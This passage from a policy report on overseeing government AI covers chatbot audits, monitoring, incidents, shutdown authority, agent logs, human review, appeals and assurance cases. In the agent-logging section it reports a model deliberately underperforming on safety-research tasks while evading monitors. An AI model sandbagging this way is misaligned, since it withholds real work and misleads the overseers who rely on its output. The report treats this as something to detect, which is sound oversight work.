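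Six questions are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for accuracy runs from about 10% to 70% for Charlie and from about 44% to 97% for the other tools. The result still justified looking for a cause. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told the committee that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, so it did poorly on questions about business taxes. More questions would have given a better estimate, but staff could have found this gap by comparing Charlie's content with the questions people asked.

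The agency had counted more than seven million conversations with Charlie, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It could have repeated the auditors' test every week with more questions, and updated the expected answers whenever tax law changed.

Extensive checking does not guarantee that monitoring works, as the audit's findings about the agency's human call staff show. The agency reviewed more than 132,000 recorded calls in 2024–25, up from almost 20,000 the year before, and had reported accuracy and call quality rates above 87% since 2019. But when the auditors called with general questions about individual taxes, only 17% of the answers were accurate.

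This comparison is partly unfair, because general questions made up only about a fifth of the calls staff answered, and staff did better on questions about a caller's own account. But the auditors also re-scored a sample of the agency's call reviews. For business taxes, the agency had rated every sampled call accurate and complete, while the auditors found that 90% were accurate and 50% were complete. In one case, a reviewer had checked only one of several answers, and the others were wrong.

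The agency also did little with the results. It spent more than 130,000 hours on these reviews, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada describes a case in which a reviewer identified a wrong answer but nobody corrected it with the caller. An agency that monitored a chatbot this way would find errors without helping the people who had relied on them.

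The Canada Revenue Agency said in its response, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), that by early November its generative AI chatbot would be able to use more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000. This should reduce the number of questions it cannot answer. But staff now have to check that the chatbot's answers change when one of those pages does, and its wording can vary between conversations. Charlie's score does not show how accurate the new chatbot is.

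### How many agencies monitor at all

American agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an AI Analytics website that puts the agencies' answers into standard categories, lists ongoing monitoring as established for only 40 of these uses and in progress for another 87. It has no information on whether the other 318 are monitored.

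Some of the 318 systems with blank entries were probably not in use yet, and teams may have monitored others without filling in the field. But even among the 127 uses with an answer, agencies had finished setting up monitoring for less than a third. When an agency leaves the entry blank, the public cannot tell whether the system is well run or neglected.

According to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, the Federal Bureau of Investigation reported that continuous monitoring and fail-safes for its nine high-impact AI uses were still in progress before the April 2026 deadline, and that it had not completed an impact assessment for any of them.

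Ontario's auditors found that the ministry had not planned to monitor the province's Document Verification Service for bias after launch. The service uses facial recognition to check people's identities before they use online government services. The supplier's 2022 test covered only 214 people, and the supplier itself reported that the group was "too small", but the ministry did not challenge the test.

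The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that the province had not decided who should track AI projects, or when, after a central committee endorsed them. For the identity service, the ministry could start by recording how often the software rejects people in different groups and how many of those rejected later prove their identity another way. It would also need to count people who abandon the process, since they may never be recorded as wrongly rejected.

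### Handling an incident

In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the Australian policy defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to certain harms, such as injury. Because the definition includes use, an incident can occur even when the software works as designed. But the definition also requires harm, so an agency that records only incidents will leave out near misses, such as a wrongful suspension that a caseworker stops in time.

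The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires agencies to give staff a way to report safety concerns and to provide suitable channels for the public. Agencies must also have a process for handling incidents, with a governance body or senior executive overseeing the remedy. Under the technical standard, staff give each incident a severity level and look for its root cause.

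Suppose the supplier updates the benefits agency's model. The new version starts scoring claims with missing income records, which should go to staff without a score. A caseworker notices and reports it. The agency then has to:

1. return to the old version, or stop scoring these claims;
2. preserve the logs and use them to list everyone affected since the update;
3. withdraw the wrong flags still waiting in caseworkers' queues;
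4. correct payments and write to the people affected without waiting for them to complain;
5. find the cause, add a test for it and repeat the acceptance tests before using the new version again.

The third step is easy to forget. Returning to the old version prevents new errors, but caseworkers continue to act on the flags they already have.

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends automatically returning a system to its last stable version after predefined critical failures, and having people decide what to do about other failures. Automatic return suits a clear fault, such as missing records receiving scores. A rise in flags needs a human decision because it may reflect a real rise in overpayments, which an automatic return would hide.

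### Who can switch the system off

When a Canadian member of parliament asked whether the tax agency should scrap Charlie, Hogan replied that this was a decision for management. An agency therefore has to settle in advance who can decide to scrap a system. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests naming who can start, stop or deactivate a system in normal conditions, and who can stop it immediately to prevent harm. It advises dividing these responsibilities among several officers where feasible.

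At the benefits agency, the head of claims might have the power to stop the model at any time, and a duty officer might have the same power at night. Caseworkers need a quick way to reach them. If the supplier hosts the model, both officials should be able to cut the connection themselves, since the supplier's help desk may be closed.

For high-impact uses, the Office of Management and Budget requires American agencies to have a plan for pausing a system that performs below an appropriate level and correcting the problem before they restart it. If they cannot reduce the risk properly, they must stop using the AI. The office's memorandum does not define an appropriate level, so each agency needs to set its own limit. The benefits agency could, for example, pause the model if estimated sensitivity falls below 70% or wrongful suspensions double.

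An official will hesitate to switch off the model if the agency has no other way to do the work. If the benefits agency has dismissed the staff who used to choose claims for review, switching off the model may leave nobody looking for overpayments. The Australian technical standard requires agencies to plan how critical systems will continue through disruptions and to test whether those plans are still relevant. The benefits agency could run without the model for one day each year to confirm that staff still know how to choose claims themselves.

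The agency also needs a plan for shutting the system down permanently, which should list the components it will disable, reuse or repurpose. Another team may have started using the model's scores to plan home visits, and would need to know that the scores are out of date. The agency should also keep the logs for as long as claimants can challenge the decisions.

### When a change requires a new assessment

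The Australian policy requires agencies to check and update their impact assessment after "a material change in the use case scope, usage or operation". The Digital Transformation Agency also says agencies should watch for changes they did not make, such as a supplier's update or a new regulation.

The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a significant modification. A modification is significant if an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which the agency uses it, alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Significant changes to the AI's context, scope or intended purpose also count.

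The American definition gives officials a more useful test because it depends on whether someone who relied on the old evidence would now be misled. They would be misled if a supplier's update lowered the model's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, even if the agency still used the model for the same purpose, but not if the update only moved a button. Under the Australian wording, officials could easily overlook the drop in sensitivity if they thought only about how their own staff used the system.

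Both rules are poorly suited to gradual drift because there may be no single update or day on which the change became material. Australia's annual review of high-risk uses offers some protection, but the rise from 6.5% to 9% could lead to 2,500 extra investigations before the review. An agency can avoid arguing over words such as "material" by setting numerical triggers at launch. The benefits agency might reopen its assessment whenever the share of flagged claims rises by a quarter and stays that high for two months.

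### Why agents need action logs

Agencies still need to examine an agent's steps as well as its final answer after launch. Two agents might each recommend the correct payment for a claimant, one by looking up her current income record and the other by using an old copy in its memory that happens to contain the same figure. The second agent will make a mistake as soon as someone's income changes, but the fault is visible only in the log of its actions.

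The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to monitor AI agents continuously. The suggested checks cover the sequence of an agent's actions, its use of tools, its memory, and whether it stays within its permissions and original goals. Agencies should also have a "control tower", a central system that shows staff which agents are running and what they are doing, and keeps an audit trail.

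The databases and other tools that an agent uses should record its actions, because the agent's own account may be incomplete or wrong. The agent should not be able to change those records. The addendum gives the example of an agent barred from deleting emails, audit logs or datasets, and advises close monitoring to make sure it complies.

If an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and takes 20 steps on each, it produces 20,000 log entries a day, too many for staff to read. Software can check all of them for clear violations, such as an attempt to open a file unrelated to the claim, while staff read a random sample of complete cases. Staff should also read the cases in which the agent took far fewer steps than usual, since it may have skipped part of the work.

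A log can show no violations even when the work is poor. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% in matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An agency can look for similar underperformance by mixing claims with known answers into an AI agent's ordinary work and tracking the agent's score for each type of claim.

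## Human review and appeals

To protect individuals, such as a claimant whose payment is about to stop, governments rely on caseworkers to check an AI system's output before it takes effect, and on officials or tribunals to review decisions when people complain. Monitoring can reveal that the system wrongly flags too many people, but it doesn't help that claimant. Agencies may also count caseworker review as a safeguard when they rate residual risk, even if they have never measured how many errors caseworkers catch.

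### What reviewers need

Reviewers are supposed to stop wrong outputs, consider circumstances missing from the data and exercise any discretion that the law leaves to a person. In the *Human review* part of its audit toolkit, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists most of what reviewers need to do this well: training, a manageable caseload, enough independence and the authority to challenge the system.

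Caseload is the easiest of these to check. One full-time reviewer with 1,600 working hours a year would have about 15 minutes for each of the 6,500 claims the benefits agency's model flags. Four reviewers would have about an hour per claim. Reviewers also need the claimant's payslips and the rule in question, because they can't check a score on its own.

Disagreeing with the AI system must also be as easy for reviewers as agreeing with it. A busy caseworker who can accept a flag with one click but has to write half a page to reject it will accept more flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The agency could ask for a short reason for either decision, so that both take the same time.

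Human review may not count in law if the reviewer only clicks to confirm the software's output. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up the successful candidates but rejects everyone the software has marked red. It treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person made the final click.

### Before, during or after the decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an AI system. Someone who approves each decision is "in the loop", someone who watches the system and intervenes in exceptional cases is "on the loop", and someone who sets its objectives and reviews its overall results is "over the loop". The paper notes that these models were designed for software that gives a person an output, so they fit agents awkwardly.

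When people approve each decision, they have a chance to stop every error before it does harm, but this costs the most. Supervision is cheaper, but supervisors can correct only what they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, makes this point after a small experiment on routing a model's outputs to reviewers, which did not test how well the reviewers performed. If the benefits agency sent caseworkers only the claims with middling scores, they would not see a wrong flag with a very high score. The agency should therefore also send them a random sample of the high-scoring claims.

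Reviewing decisions after a complaint lets staff focus on the people who object, but their payments may already have stopped by then. Some systems must act too quickly for a person to approve the action first. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, and tells agencies to find another suitable form of oversight in such cases.

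### Green's critique

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them.

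For example, officials at the benefits agency might learn that three-quarters of the model's flags are wrong, but approve the model anyway because a caseworker will check each flag. If the caseworker then missed many of the errors and a claimant complained, managers could blame the caseworker, and nobody would have to defend the decision to buy the model. Green also objects to relying on a right to human review, because it leaves the injured person to discover the mistake and ask for help.

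He would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

Green's second flaw depends largely on the first. If caseworkers caught nearly every wrong flag, officials would be right to take comfort from them.

### What reviewers catch

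*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed in advance whether each suggestion would be correct, rather than using a live chatbot, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

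| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without the chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one, with a correlation of 0.04 between perceived and actual accuracy.

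Caseworkers using the best chatbots scored about 20 points below the chatbots themselves. That gap is a weak reason to remove caseworkers, because real chatbots are not that accurate. On a subset of the questions, the chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% in multiple-choice form and 76% when it had to write its own answer.

Public health workers have shown a similar weakness. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India (ASHAs) followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers in clear-cut cases and 58.7% of its incorrect ones.

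In a European Commission experiment on whether people correct discrimination by AI, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), they were as likely to follow a system that was not designed to be fair as one that was. Public agencies also hire staff and make loans, though the experiment did not test government decisions.

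Other results are more favourable to human review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. At a benefits agency, rejecting correct advice would let real overpayments through.

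Green's paper itself discusses a case in which staff caught errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. When a fault produced wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow them. They could also see the allegations, so they could judge the family's situation without the score.

Some laboratory studies probably exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the other studies had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. This objection applies less to Gosciak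 and colleagues' study, which tested real caseworkers, although only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. There is little evidence from ordinary offices, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Designing the review and testing it

If oversight works only in some conditions, an agency can try to create those conditions and test the result. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU AI Act should require such tests. It accepts much of the critique. In an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

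The Digital Transformation Agency suggests building systems that offer several options instead of one answer, remind users of the system's limits and warn them when they have accepted a risky decision. Another approach is to split the review into narrow questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Reviewers who checked each legal requirement separately, with an assistant that cited the documents, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than people working alone. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt.

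Good design does not always have this effect, and users' opinions are a poor guide to whether it has. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen for checking an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and with more confidence, but not meaningfully more accurately. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that drafted follow-up questions about unemployment claims in Colorado. All eight officials who used the tool called it useful, but quality assurance staff who compared drafts without knowing who had used it found no overall improvement. The tool saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could have been due to chance.

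A direct test is to plant known errors in reviewers' work. The ICO suggests something similar, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The benefits agency could do it this way:

1. choose closed claims for which experts have established the right answer;
2. attach wrong flags to some and correct flags to others;
3. mix them into caseworkers' ordinary queues, with a block on any letter or change of payment;
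4. count how many flags of each type the caseworkers reject;
5. give the same claims, without flags, to other caseworkers.

The correct flags are necessary because a caseworker who rejected every flag would catch every planted error. The last step separates automation bias from the difficulty of the claims. If caseworkers without flags judge 85% of the correct claims properly and those with wrong flags only 60%, the flags probably account for the 25-point difference. Caseworkers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are planted. Managers should use the results to change caseloads, screens and training before they consider disciplining anyone, or caseworkers will spend their time looking for the test claims.

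Suppose caseworkers reject 120 of 200 planted wrong flags. They have caught 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 53% to 67%. Applied to the model's 4,900 wrong flags a year, this gives:

- caught: 60% of 4,900 = 2,940
- missed: 40% of 4,900 = 1,960

The earlier benefit calculation assumed that staff would wrongly suspend payments to only one in ten of the people whose correct claims they reviewed. If each missed flag leads to a suspension, there are 1,960 suspensions instead of the 210 under the present process. At $1,000 each, the 1,750 extra suspensions cost $1.75m:

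$0.70m − $0.40m − $1.75m = −$1.45m

The small gain from the model has become a large loss, although a person checks every flag.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Agencies often have a figure that is easier to collect, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are not reading the files. A high rate is also hard to interpret. In the table below, one team rejects 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, while the other rejects flags at random.

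| | Team that reads the files | Team that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, of 4,900 | 2,940 | 2,337 |
| Correct flags rejected, of 1,600 | 160 | 763 |
| All flags rejected, of 6,500 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Override rate | 48% | 48% |

In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers reported following a chatbot about 70% of the time, and this rate did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots. A manager who saw only that rate could not have told whether the chatbot was always right or was wrong almost half the time.

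The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons, which make the count of overrides more useful. If 40 caseworkers record that they rejected a flag because the model counted a housing supplement as income, the agency has found a fault in the model. The agency should still plant test claims among the real ones, because the log doesn't show errors that every reviewer missed.

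### Too few people to review

All of this requires staff, and some agencies have been losing them. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support for it. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

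His conditions were that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that they should run without a person only where an agency has good risk management, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone between them and the outside. He also called for regulation of AI. His examples concerned networks and IT tools, so he may not have been thinking of decisions about food aid or farm loans.

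Officials from other agencies at the conference described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop, and said by way of analogy that whoever gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. The National Institutes of Health was building a system to apply policies and data rules to its AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration used only specific models and monitored them continuously. The State Department had added AI training for new foreign service officers.

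Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent could do to a network, but they would not reveal a wrong decision made within the agent's permissions. A monitor that checks for access to forbidden files isn't designed to detect a wrongly refused loan. The Office of Management and Budget still requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses. An agency that can't staff the review it promised should remove that safeguard from its impact assessment and rate the risk again. It could then narrow the system's task or focus its few reviewers on the decisions that could hurt people most.

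### From notice to appeal

People can't do much to challenge a decision if they don't know that the agency used AI or why it decided against them. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to tell people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and to explain how to seek a review. Influence includes recommending a decision to an official, so the advice still applies when a caseworker approves the AI's recommendation.

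People then need to know the reasons for the decision. The guidance recommends explaining why the system produced one result rather than another and focusing on the factors that mattered most. For the benefits agency, this means explaining the model's flag and the caseworker's decision separately. The model may have flagged a claim partly because the claimant's rent was high, while the caseworker reduced the payment because the claimant's income exceeded the legal limit. The claimant needs the caseworker's reason to contest the reduction, and the model's reason to argue that the agency chose her claim unfairly.

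When a claimant asks for reconsideration, a different officer, preferably a more senior one, should review the claim. Ideally, that officer should read the claimant's evidence before seeing the model's score or the first caseworker's conclusion. Even then, the result may depend on who reviews the claim. Magesh and colleagues describe American benefits decisions as "benefits roulette" because the outcome may depend more on the official than on the facts.

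In Australia, a person affected by a decision may then be able to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considers whether the decision was correct or preferable, while a court conducting judicial review considers only whether it was lawful. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to ensure that someone can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the AI did. An agency that knows only its supplier's sales material could not answer them.

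American agencies may adapt an existing appeals process to cover decisions made with high-impact AI, but should avoid unnecessarily burdening people who appeal. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions but requires four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London local government, warns that the duty to explain a system's logic clearly may deter organisations from using this freedom. The ICO (2026) has drafted guidance on the safeguards, citing evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

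### What appeals reveal about errors

When an appeal overturns a decision, staff should record why. If the claimant produced a new payslip, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. If the caseworker ignored a payslip already on file, the review was at fault. If the software applied the wrong rule, the same mistake has probably affected other people, and the agency should find them and correct their payments too. Overturned decisions also make good planted claims, because they are real errors that a reviewer has already missed.

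This works only if the agency acts on what it learns. The Australian government failed to act on tribunal rulings against debts from its rule-based Robodebt scheme.

A small number of appeals says much less. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers accept all 1,600 correct flags and miss 1,960 wrong ones, so the agency decides against 3,560 people. One in ten of those with a wrong decision appeals, as do 2% of the others, and the tribunal gets every case right:

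- successful appeals: 10% of 1,960 = 196
- unsuccessful appeals: 2% of 1,600 = 32
- decisions overturned: 196 ÷ 3,560 ≈ 5.5%
- decisions actually wrong: 1,960 ÷ 3,560 ≈ 55%

The agency could truthfully announce that appeals had overturned fewer than 6% of its decisions, but this would be misleading. It would be just as misleading to conclude from the 86% success rate among the 228 appeals that 86% of all decisions were wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. A fall in appeals does not prove that decisions have improved either, because the agency may have shortened the deadline for appealing or written a more confusing letter.

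Random audits can find errors that nobody contests. In American unemployment insurance, claimants and employers can appeal to an administrative law judge, and quality assurance teams also check a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. Some of those applicants may have been ineligible, since an agency can deny an ineligible person for the wrong reason. Even so, an agency that looked only at appeals could miss a problem of that size.

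The benefits agency could recheck 200 of the decisions that nobody appealed. Of these 3,332 decisions, 1,764 are wrong, so the sample should contain about 106 errors. At $100 a review, the recheck would cost $20,000.

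## Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

After all these checks, the benefits agency would have a signed impact assessment, a legal opinion, its own test results, the supplier's evaluation report, monitoring figures and a record of appeals. Even if every document were accurate, a reader might not be able to tell whether the agency should be using the flagging model. For example, the supplier may have tested version 3 and the agency version 4, while the lawyer may have read a specification that predates the latest change in the law.

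Documents in a folder can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. For instance, the benefit calculation is based on far fewer wrongful suspensions than the test with planted errors suggests. If different teams wrote the two documents, each can truthfully say it has done its work.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its author has to say which document supports which conclusion, and why, so a conflict like this one is much harder to overlook.

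### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model finds at least 80% of overpayments". The evidence is what someone measured or recorded, such as a test in which the model found 160 of 200 overpayments. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: testers drew the cases at random, experts established the right answers, and the agency will use the same version on the same kinds of cases.

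Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. Here the test score is exactly 80%, but the confidence interval runs from 74% to 85%. The evidence supports "around 80%" better than "at least 80%", so the agency has to reword the claim or test more cases.

The method comes from safety engineering. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring every offshore operator to submit a safety case explaining why its installation was safe enough. A regulator can list the valves that all platforms must have but cannot foresee every way a particular platform might fail. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed a notation for drawing such arguments as trees, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

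### A case for the benefits agency

The top claim has to state the setting. For the flagging model, it might read: "When trained caseworkers use version 4 of the model to choose which claims to review, and no payment changes until an officer has decided the claim, the model's use is lawful and beneficial, and it works as intended." This claim would not cover version 5 or another team's use of the scores to plan home visits.

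| Subclaim | Evidence | Why it supports the subclaim | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use is lawful | All tests in the traceability table passed; a lawyer found no unlawful decision among 300 suspensions | Each rule has a basis in the statute, and officers follow the statute in practice | The model may have learned from past cases in which staff wrongly counted the housing supplement |
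| The use is beneficial | The calculation shows a gain of $20,000 a year | It counts claimants' losses as well as the agency's budget | Caseworkers may catch fewer wrong flags than it assumes |
| The system works as intended | The model passed its acceptance tests, and live results are within their thresholds | The test claims resemble real ones, and staff also check unflagged claims | Claimants may have new kinds of income that were rare in the training data |

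Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The agency has to answer each one with evidence or weaken the claim. To answer the first doubt, someone could recalculate a sample of the past cases.

The agency already has evidence on the doubt about benefit, and it is bad news. The 40% of wrong flags that caseworkers missed in the planted-error test turn the yearly gain into a loss of $1.45m. The head of claims might object that caseworkers also make mistakes under the present process, for which the agency only assumed a rate of one in ten. That is a fair objection. But if caseworkers miss 40% there too, they wrongly suspend payments to 840 people now and would do so to 1,960 with the model. The 1,120 extra suspensions would still leave a loss:

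$0.70m − $0.40m − $1.12m = −$0.82m

The model breaks even if it leads to no more than 300 suspensions beyond the original figure of 210 under the present process, or 510 in total. To stay within that limit, caseworkers would have to catch about 90% of the 4,900 wrong flags. The agency can try to reach that level through training and smaller caseloads, or it can drop the claim and the model.

### What each kind of evidence can show

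| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot show | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The agency told staff what to do | Whether they do it | When the law or the policy changes |
| Signed assessment | A named official considered the listed risks and accepted them | Whether the ratings were right | At the review date, or when the use changes materially |
| Supplier test | How one version scored on the supplier's cases | How it does on the agency's cases | When the supplier changes the model |
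| Own test | How one version did on a sample of the agency's cases | How staff will respond to it; very rare failures | When the version changes or new cases stop resembling the sample |
| Live outcome data | What happened to claimants and payments | Errors nobody looked for; what would have happened without the system | When the system, the staff or the claimants change |
| Independent audit | What an outsider found within a stated scope and period | Anything outside that scope or period | At the next audit date, or after a major change |
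| User complaints | That a particular failure can happen | How common it is | Once a tested fix is in place, as a sign of current performance |

Policy documents and signed assessments are evidence that the agency followed a procedure, while outcome data is evidence of whether the result was good. An audit can provide either kind, depending on whether the auditors read meeting minutes or reopened claims. The two kinds can conflict. The Canada Revenue Agency reviewed its staff's calls extensively, but callers kept getting wrong answers.

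Evidence of procedure still matters, partly because the law sometimes requires the procedure, as with the bias check that South Wales Police failed to make. It also matters for rare disasters, since an agency can't wait for a major data breach to learn whether its security is adequate. But procedural evidence alone does not support a claim about results.

The agency should record the date or event on which each item of evidence expires. For example, when the supplier installs version 5, the test of version 4 expires, and the subclaim that relied on it has no support until someone repeats the test on version 5.

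### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

Suppliers may offer a certificate instead of test results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To certify a supplier, an outside body checks that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The supplier decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

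An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate, fair or lawful. In its example of a bias audit, the UK government lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for organisational processes, and lists other standards for measuring bias and deciding how much is acceptable. Two suppliers could both hold valid certificates even if one's model found 90% of overpaid claims and the other's found 60%, provided each had assessed and managed its risks as the standard requires.

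In the benefits agency's case, a certificate could support a smaller claim, for example that the supplier is likely to notice a fault and deal with it in an orderly way. The agency should first check the certificate's scope, because it might cover the supplier's chatbots but not the flagging model.

### A framework from the US Defense Department

The Defense Department's AI office worked with two research organisations on a claims-based method for assuring government AI. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) want a single argument to combine the safety, cyber security, performance and legal reviews that separate teams now carry out. They describe a robot that passes two such reviews. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks the mechanical parts, but neither asks whether an enemy could make the robot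 move dangerously by tricking its sensors.

Every system has the same top claim: within its defined scope, it will "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The work then has three phases:

1. *Prepare.* The team describes the need and the system, divides the top claim into subclaims, and decides what evidence each one requires and how reviewers will accept it.
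2. *Establish.* The team assesses the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes and submits the case for review, repeating these steps until the reviewers accept it.
3. *Maintain.* The team monitors the system in use and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a possible new risk.

The framework's most useful feature is that the team chooses the types of evidence before it has any results. The framework is weaker on what counts as success, because it sets no acceptable level of performance or risk. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, even if they are wrong. The second phase continues until they accept the case, and abandoning the system is not one of its listed steps.

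Kapusta and colleagues expect the framework to help the department field AI faster, but they report no trial of it and say it needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

### The Nimrod review

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. The best-known example comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on it would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

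Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the work as complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to catch this.

The format of an assurance case encourages this mistake because its writers start with the desired conclusion and then look for support. Outcome evidence doesn't prevent it. A clean record cannot rule out a rare failure, even though decades of flying without a disaster looked like strong evidence. An official at the benefits agency who has already signed the supplier's contract might treat the planted-error test as a staff training matter and leave the benefit calculation unchanged.

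Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and plainer, rename them "risk cases" and have the people who operate the equipment help write them. Defenders of assurance cases add that authors should record the evidence against each claim, state how confident they are and let a critic challenge the result.

The benefits agency could put every adverse finding, including failed tests, next to the subclaim it threatens and explain why it is continuing. To state its confidence in the top claim, it has to combine its confidence in the subclaims. If officials are 90% sure of each of the three subclaims, and the subclaims could fail independently, they should be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³). If the subclaims are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. These percentages are rough judgements, and two careful officials may disagree widely.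 Writing them down still makes doubts harder to ignore, because an official who has put "60%" beside "lawful" will find it hard to approve a launch.

Critics should come from outside the project team and try to show that the top claim is false. They should list their own doubts before reading the agency's, because the agency may have included only doubts it can answer. Their objections should remain in the document, with the agency's replies and the name of whoever decided to proceed. The agency can also test the critics by planting a flaw in a draft, such as a test result from the wrong version, to see whether they find it.

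### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

If an institution assumes that its system works, the people it accuses have to prove that it doesn't. This happened to Britain's subpostmasters, who run local post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, rule-based accounting software with no machine learning. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office told subpostmasters to cover them and prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused errors in branch accounts.

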